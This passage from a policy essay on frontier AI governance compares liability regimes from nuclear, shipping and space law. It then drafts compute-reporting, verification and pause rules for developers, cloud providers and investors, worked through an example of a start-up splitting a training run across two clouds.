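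Investors normally pay nothing under any of the five laws. That is a strong precedent for leaving passive funders out of a liability rule, although the laws don't all protect investors in the same way. The aircraft and land rules expressly protect owners and lenders, while shareholders rely mainly on limited liability under ordinary company law.

The laws differ most on what a cloud provider would owe, which ranges from nothing to $800 million. The case for exempting nuclear suppliers is weaker for cloud providers, because a pump maker has usually left the site long before an accident, whereas a cloud provider is still running the machines. But a provider that could owe $800 million for a customer's mistake has good reason to refuse small developers. The tanker approach, a limited and insured share backed by a fund, is a better compromise, though insurers would have to be willing to sell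 the cover.

Nuclear and shipping law would also give different results if a thief stole the model's weights and used them to attack the hospitals. Under the Paris Convention, an operator generally remains liable for nuclear material stolen from its site. A shipowner owes nothing if a third party who intended the damage was its sole cause, though the fund still pays the victims. The nuclear rule would give the developer a much stronger reason to guard its weights, but it could also make the developer liable for an attack years later, when the stolen model is no more dangerous than ones anybody can download.

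Or suppose the investor orders the developer to skip a safety test. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that a parent company is liable under the contaminated-land law if it directs a site's pollution-related operations itself. Under that rule, an investor that took over safety decisions could have to pay. Under the nuclear rule, it would still owe victims nothing, which is hard to defend when the investor caused the accident.

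Under all three treaties, victims can identify someone to claim from without investigating the cause. A public authority designates the reactor operator, ships have registered owners, and countries register the objects they launch. New York and Illinois will have something similar once large developers file their disclosure statements, but it won't cover small developers.

Making one company liable also gives a business a reason to put its risky work in a subsidiary with few assets. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability had raised the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Compulsory insurance reduces this problem.

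### Paying for harm and preventing it

A duty to compensate doesn't require anyone to take a particular precaution. The space treaties impose these duties separately. Pedrazzi explains that under one treaty the launching state must pay for damage even if it broke no rule, while another requires governments to authorise and continuously supervise private space activities. The nuclear commentary likewise describes the convention as a supplement to safety regulation.

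It is hard to tell how many accidents liability prevents by itself. According to ITOPF, an industry body that advises on spills, large oil spills from tankers fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to fewer than two a year in the 2010s. The compensation system grew over the same period, but governments also required double hulls and navigation improved, so liability may account for only a small part of the decline.

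Liability can give a party a reason to supervise. Schrogl and Davies observe that countries can reduce their exposure by reviewing the safety of launches before licensing them. But that reason extends only to damage the party would have to pay for. In the nuclear row of the table, the developer's insurer pays the same $500 million whether the damage is $1 billion or $10 billion, so neither company gains financially from keeping the damage to the lower figure.

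Liability also does nothing about a dangerous act that happens to cause no harm. If the developer leaves its test network open and the model never finds the gap, there are no victims to compensate, and the developer learns that it can save money by being careless. A regulator that wants the network closed has to require it directly and be able to fine the developer before an accident.

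## Writing a rule that binds several parties

A regulator can fine a developer before an accident only if it knows about the training run, and it may need other companies' records to find out. In 2024 four US senators proposed collecting such records from chip sellers and cloud providers. They dropped some of the proposal's most useful parts when they turned it into a bill, which never became law.

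### The senators' framework and the bill that followed

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for mitigating extreme AI risks in April 2024 and asked for comments by 17 May, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office. The framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that are either general-purpose or meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work.

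Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing hardware would report large purchases or use and vet their customers. Developers would notify the government before they start training a model, build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and protect the model from theft. They would also need a licence before releasing it. For a riskier model, the licence might restrict access to vetted customers.

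In December 2024 the four senators and a fifth, Maggie Hassan, introduced a bill that MeriTalk describes as based on the framework. U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would create an office in the Commerce Department to write standards for each party. Data-centre owners would tell the office where their large sites were. Chip sellers and cloud providers would check only their foreign customers. Developers would follow standards for testing and security and report that they had done so. Before releasing a model, a developer would run a test designed by the office and submit the results. The office could then review the model and prohibit its release.

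The bill left out the duty to give notice before training, and it no longer required anyone to report large-scale use by American customers. It also gave the office no power to stop a training run. The bill was introduced two weeks before that Congress ended, and *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, from AIP's FYI, lists no later action.

More recent bills focus mostly on developers. Crowell & Moring reports bipartisan support for making frontier developers adopt a risk framework. The FRONTIER Act would do this. It would require the least of companies that only use other firms' AI tools (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the bill's sponsors was still reworking it at the end of November. Senate negotiators also want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe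 models*).

### Chips in return for oversight

A government could also let developers accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes this for companies first and then for countries. Developers would give notice of large runs and might later need approval for them. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised usage reports. The government would halt any run that broke the rules and could penalise both the developer and the data centre, depending on how far each was at fault. Countries in the scheme would refuse to export large numbers of chips to countries without similar rules.

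*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal, takes a similar approach to rented chips. Cloud providers would log each customer's use and refuse large amounts of compute to anyone whose identity they hadn't verified.

| | April 2024 framework | December 2024 bill | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Reports large purchases; vets buyers | Checks foreign buyers | Reports transfers; withholds chips from those outside the scheme |
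| Cloud provider | Reports large use; vets customers | Checks foreign customers | Reports large foreign jobs |
| Data-centre owner | No separate duty | Reports location and owner | Reports large sites; accepts audits |
| Developer before training | Gives notice | No notice | Gives notice; later, perhaps, gets approval |
| Developer before release | Gets a licence | Tests the model and submits results | Accepts independent tests; later, perhaps, gets approval |
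| Outside funder | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| What the government can stop | Release | Release | Training and, perhaps, release |

Withholding chips is a strong threat because, as Belfield points out, chips go out of date too quickly to be worth stockpiling. The threat is much weaker against a developer that already has enough chips for its next model. Belfield also accepts that the scheme would encourage smuggling and could look unfair to the countries it excludes.

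No country has adopted the whole scheme, but parts of it exist. The November 2026 rule on renting out chips uses a data centre's need for new hardware in much the same way. On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company it had investigated for suspected smuggling, to its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

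Two bills go further. A March 2026 bill to halt new AI data centres would also restrict exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without similar protections, according to Converge Digest. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules for it. Developers would then need a permit and would have to open their data centres to the agency (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). It is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the Act.

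Belfield expects the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars, more than any start-up could raise, and wants the compute threshold to rise as those runs grow. But the American state laws have kept their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and a well-funded start-up can now afford a run of that size. A rule therefore has to work for companies the regulator has never heard of.

### One run on two clouds

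Suppose an American start-up raises $200 million and plans a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, so the start-up needs about 32,500 of them. At $2 per chip-hour it pays about $140 million. It rents half the chips from provider A and half from provider B, and neither provider knows about the other.

| | Provider A | Provider B | Lead investor | Start-up |
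|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16,250 | 16,250 | May not know | 32,500 |
| Chip-hours | 35.1 million | 35.1 million | May not know | 70.2 million |
| Cost | $70 million | $70 million | $140 million, from the budget | $140 million |
| Estimated compute | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | Roughly 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Knows that it is all for one model? | No | No | Probably | Yes |

The December 2024 bill would not have required anyone to announce this run. The providers would not have had to check the customer, because it is American. If each data centre held only these chips, it would also have been below the reporting threshold, with about a sixth of the required capacity, or a third if capacity is measured in 8-bit arithmetic.

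The earlier proposal for providers to issue warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold wouldn't help much, because each provider would reach 50% only on day 90, as the run finished. The general problem, which Ansari describes, is that each provider's billing records cover only its own machines.

Adding the two sets of records together would show that the start-up had used 10²⁶ FLOP, but not whether it had trained one model or twenty. Only the start-up knows that, and only the start-up knows it before training begins. It should therefore report the total, and the other parties should supply facts that make a false report easy to notice. A simple version of the rule could have three duties:

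1. *Developer.* Anyone who plans to train a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, or to have another person train it, must notify the regulator 30 days before training starts. The notice must give the planned total, the dates, every source of compute, the developer's owners and the name of a person who can stop the run. The developer must correct the notice if the plan grows by more than a fifth, and report the final total afterwards.
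2. *Cloud provider.* Before agreeing to supply a customer with more than 7 million H100-hours in any 12 months, a provider must verify who the customer is and who owns it. It must also obtain either the number of the customer's notice or a signed statement that no notice is necessary. It then sends the regulator the customer's chip-hours every month.
3. *Lead investor.* Anyone who leads an investment of more than $100 million in an AI developer must obtain its compute budget and its plans for large training runs, and send the regulator a copy.

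The exact numbers are open to argument. The provider's threshold of seven million H100-hours is about 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak speed, a tenth of the developer's threshold. It has to be much lower because a developer can divide its orders. But it will also cover any business that runs about 800 H100s all year, including many that only answer customers' questions, so the provider's duty should be light. At the end of 2025 the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for at most 25,000 customers of that size. The real number is probably far smaller because a few companies use so many of the chips.

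### What the provider confirms and what the investor is asked

Provider A has to confirm the start-up's identity, the chips and hours in the contract, and that the notice number belongs to this customer. It doesn't have to confirm the planned total or the quality of the start-up's safety tests, because it can't see either. The regulator should tell A only whether the notice number is valid, so that A doesn't learn how much the start-up is buying from A's competitor.

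*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports an objection that customer checks by cloud providers are incompatible with privacy rules. It also expresses doubt that monitoring customers' activity would be legally and commercially viable at the necessary scale. The draft avoids most of the problem because providers report nothing about the content of customers' work. Owners' names are still personal data, so the statute should expressly authorise providers to collect them.

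The regulator can then compare the reports. The providers' records show 70.2 million chip-hours, which at peak speed would be 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the start-up declares 10²⁶ FLOP, it is claiming to have used 40% of the peak, which is normal, but a figure of 6 × 10²⁵ would mean only 24%. The lower figure would be a good reason to ask for the records of individual jobs, though it wouldn't prove the report false, because the chips may have broken down often or run smaller experiments. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose audits of cloud providers that use the same multiplication. They rate the method as moderately effective and note that it would work across several providers only if they shared information.

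The investor is the only outsider likely to see both cloud contracts in one budget. The budget alone can't establish total compute, because $140 million buys 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $1.50 per chip-hour but only 6.7 × 10²⁵ at $3. But if a start-up budgets $140 million for training while telling each provider that it plans nothing large, the regulator has an obvious reason to ask about the discrepancy.

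The regulator can also usefully ask the investor which subsidiary will sign the contracts and whether the start-up has insurance, since the investor's lawyers will want to know both anyway. Asking whether the model will be safe would achieve little, because the investor would probably repeat the start-up's own answer and the regulator might mistake it for an independent assessment.

### Adding up compute across companies

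The developer's total should include all compute used to train the model, "whoever supplied, owned or paid for it". This wording covers training split between two cloud providers or between a start-up's two subsidiaries, because compute is counted per model. The count should have no time limit, since a developer could otherwise pause training and resume with the count back at zero.

The provider has to count chip-hours by customer, because it can't tell which model they belong to. Its count should include the customer's affiliates. State laws define affiliates by control, which may miss a joint venture that four companies own equally. A better rule would include anyone who owns at least a quarter of the customer, and anyone who contributes money or compute specifically for the run.

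Counting by site works badly here. According to Legisletter's *S. 4214*, the March 2026 data centre bill defines a data centre as a single site or "connected sites under common ownership". That definition is sensible for a bill about construction, but it would never count A's and B's sites together because they have different owners.

Providers will miss some affiliates because owners can hide behind other companies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest software that searches corporate filings for hidden links, but they describe it as a check before a sale, not ongoing monitoring. The regulator is better placed to find these links later. If a customer of provider A and an apparently unrelated customer of provider B list the same owner, neither provider can see the match, but a regulator with both reports can.

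### Chips the developer owns

Now suppose the start-up buys 16,250 chips and rents the rest from A. No outside company has billing records for the half of the run on the start-up's own chips. The start-up should have to file the same monthly report on those chips as a provider would, but this adds little if the start-up is dishonest.

Some outside evidence is still available. The chip seller can report how many chips it delivered. Belfield argues that a useful registry could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and the largest American cloud companies. The start-up's half of the run would need about 23 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip as before, and the electricity supplier would have billing records for that power.

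Inspectors can count the machines, but export inspectors are used to looking for missing chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro helped smuggle servers to China and used non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. A developer that wants to hide a training run would instead conceal chips it has. An inspector who only checks serial numbers against the developer's list will learn nothing about chips left off it. The inspection should therefore start from the seller's records and the electricity bill, and cover the developer's other sites if the numbers don't match.

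### When a provider may rely on its customer

If A were liable whenever a customer lied, it would probably refuse start-ups without a long record. But if A could rely on any signed form, it would have no reason to read the form. Avellar and Grunewald describe a reasonable compromise in export law, under which a chip maker is responsible for a reseller's plans only if it knew of them, but can't protect itself by ignoring warning signs.

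A compute rule could protect a provider from penalties for a customer's false statement if the provider:

- verified the customer's identity and owners, and checked any notice number with the regulator;
- reported the customer's chip-hours accurately;
- followed up any warning sign, and told the regulator if the answer didn't explain it.

Suppose the start-up signs a statement that it plans no run above the threshold, and then asks A for an unusually fast connection to B's data centre. A must ask why the start-up needs the connection, but doesn't have to work out what the start-up is doing. If A gets no good answer within, say, ten days, it tells the regulator and leaves the machines running. A provider that ignores this warning sign loses its protection.

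The regulator should publish the list of warning signs, since a provider can't be expected to guess them. One easy check is whether the customer's declared use fits its known business. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as having low effectiveness, so passing it shouldn't count for much. A mismatch is still informative, and a small furniture company that orders 16,250 chips should at least have to explain why.

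The protection should have limits. A can rely on the start-up's statement for the planned total, but not for the number of chip-hours A itself supplied, and A can't assume that B has already checked the start-up. The statement should expire after six months or when the start-up's order grows by more than a quarter, because the start-up may sign it honestly and later change its plans.

### Who may stop the run

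The start-up should always be able to stop its own run, which is why the notice names a person with that power. The regulator should be able to order a pause if the start-up gave no notice or gave a seriously false one. Letting the regulator stop a properly reported run because the model looks dangerous is a much bigger step. It requires a regulator that can judge the model, and the legislature should debate it separately instead of hiding it in a reporting rule.

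The order should go to the start-up first, and to both providers at once if the start-up doesn't obey. Stopping only A may slow the run without ending it. If A cuts off access to its chips on day 30 and the start-up can continue on B's, the remaining 60 days of work takes 120 days, and the start-up finishes the model on day 150. The order should also forbid the start-up from resuming the run elsewhere from a saved copy, and should require the providers to preserve the copies they hold.

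A mistaken ten-day pause would cost the start-up nearly $16 million in rent for idle chips. The regulator should be able to order a pause of up to ten days by itself, but need a court's approval for a longer one. If the court finds that the regulator had no reasonable basis for the order, the government should pay the rent. The providers need protection from breach-of-contract claims when they obey the order.

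Neither A nor B should have to decide alone that a run is dangerous. They can still suspend a customer for ordinary reasons, such as unpaid bills or an attack on their network.

### Separate or joint liability

Each party should be liable for its own breach of a reporting or checking duty. If company B ignores a warning sign and company A doesn't, only B should pay the fine. Joint liability would make A responsible for a company it doesn't control and may not know about.

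Several sources of information also let the legislature use smaller fines. Suppose B expects $20 million in profit from its $70 million contract and would lose all of it by reporting a problem. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to deter it. If the start-up's notice and the investor's copy raise the chance to one in two, it would only have to exceed $40 million. The December 2024 bill would have allowed fines of up to $1 million a day, or $90 million over the whole run, which would deter B in the second case but not in the first.

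Compensation is harder, because separate liability can leave victims unpaid. Suppose the finished model causes $1 billion in damage, and a court finds the start-up 80% responsible and B 20%. B pays $200 million. The start-up owes $800 million but has only $60 million left from its investors, so $740 million of the damage goes uncompensated. Full joint liability between the start-up and both providers would cover the shortfall, but A could then have to pay hundreds of millions despite having done everything correctly.

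A better way to reduce the gap is to require the start-up to buy insurance before training begins. With $500 million of cover, the shortfall would drop to $240 million, which an industry fund like the one for oil tankers could pay. At the 1% chance of disaster assumed in earlier examples, a fair premium would be $5 million, less than 4% of the compute bill. Insurers would charge more, and may refuse to cover a risk they can't estimate. Liability should be separate unless a company knowingly helps to hide a run, in which case it should share liability for all the resulting harm.

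### What the contracts may change

A and B will both try to move their costs to the start-up, and much of this is harmless. A can charge a fee for its checks, hire an outside firm to do them, or require the start-up to supply documents by a set date. But A should remain liable if the outside firm does the work badly.

The rule should forbid A from recovering its fines from the start-up. If the start-up has promised to reimburse A's fines, A has much less reason to check anything, and a $40 million fine for A's mistake could take most of the start-up's remaining $60 million. Letting A recover compensation it pays to victims is less objectionable, since this can put the cost on the party that caused the harm, but it shouldn't reduce what victims can claim from A.

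The statute should also make a confidentiality clause unenforceable against the regulator if it would prevent a provider or investor from sending a required report. Otherwise, a start-up with several funding offers could refuse any investor who wouldn't agree to stay silent.

### Signs that the rule is failing

A rule that binds several parties can fail even when most of them obey it. The regulator should look for such failures from the first year.

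| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate reports | Two companies report the same chip-hours, or a site reports more hours than its chips could supply | Only the company with the end customer's contract reports usage |
| Everyone relies on someone else's check | Several files cite the same document and nobody can say who verified it | Name one party for each original check; audit a sample |
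| Providers refuse lawful customers | Refusals of new or small developers rise, and few of them mention a warning sign | Written reasons, a published list of warning signs, and clearance by the regulator |
| Shell companies without assets | A new company with few staff orders a great deal of compute and closes soon afterwards | Insurance before training; liability for the people and companies behind it |

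*Duplicate reports* are likely because cloud providers rent chips from each other. Suppose 4,000 of A's chips belong to a smaller provider, C. If both companies report them, the regulator will count an extra 8.6 million chip-hours and overestimate the start-up's compute by about 12%. C should instead report that it rented the chips to A, and A should report the start-up's use. Putting the notice number on every report would make any remaining duplicates easy to find.

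*Relying on someone else's check* is harder to notice, because each file looks complete. The investor may assume two large cloud providers have examined the start-up, while the providers assume nobody would invest $200 million without examining it. All three may have copied the list of owners from the start-up's presentation. An auditor can check for this by choosing a few customers and asking each company which facts it confirmed from an independent source. Avellar and Grunewald suggest accredited private auditors for export checks, partly because the government has too few staff, but no accreditation system exists yet.

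Providers need to record refusals, or the regulator will hear only from the customers who complain. They could report every year how many large orders they refused and why. A high number isn't necessarily bad, since some of those customers may have been hiding something. But if A rejects nine of ten start-ups and gives "compliance risk" as the reason each time, it is probably avoiding the cost of checking them. The regulator could let a start-up apply for a certificate that confirms its identity, owners and insurance. A and B could both rely on it instead of each repeating the checks, and neither could then refuse the start-up because of doubts about those facts.

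Shell companies defeat most penalties, because a fine means little to a company with no money. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would impose a "corporate death penalty" on entities that try to get around its prohibitions. That would deter an established company, but the owners of a shell may have planned to close it after the run anyway. The act's prison sentences of up to 20 years for individuals are a more serious threat to them, but are far too severe for a late or careless report. A more proportionate reporting rule would make anyone who controls the shell pay its fines, and would forbid providers from starting the service until they have seen proof of insurance.
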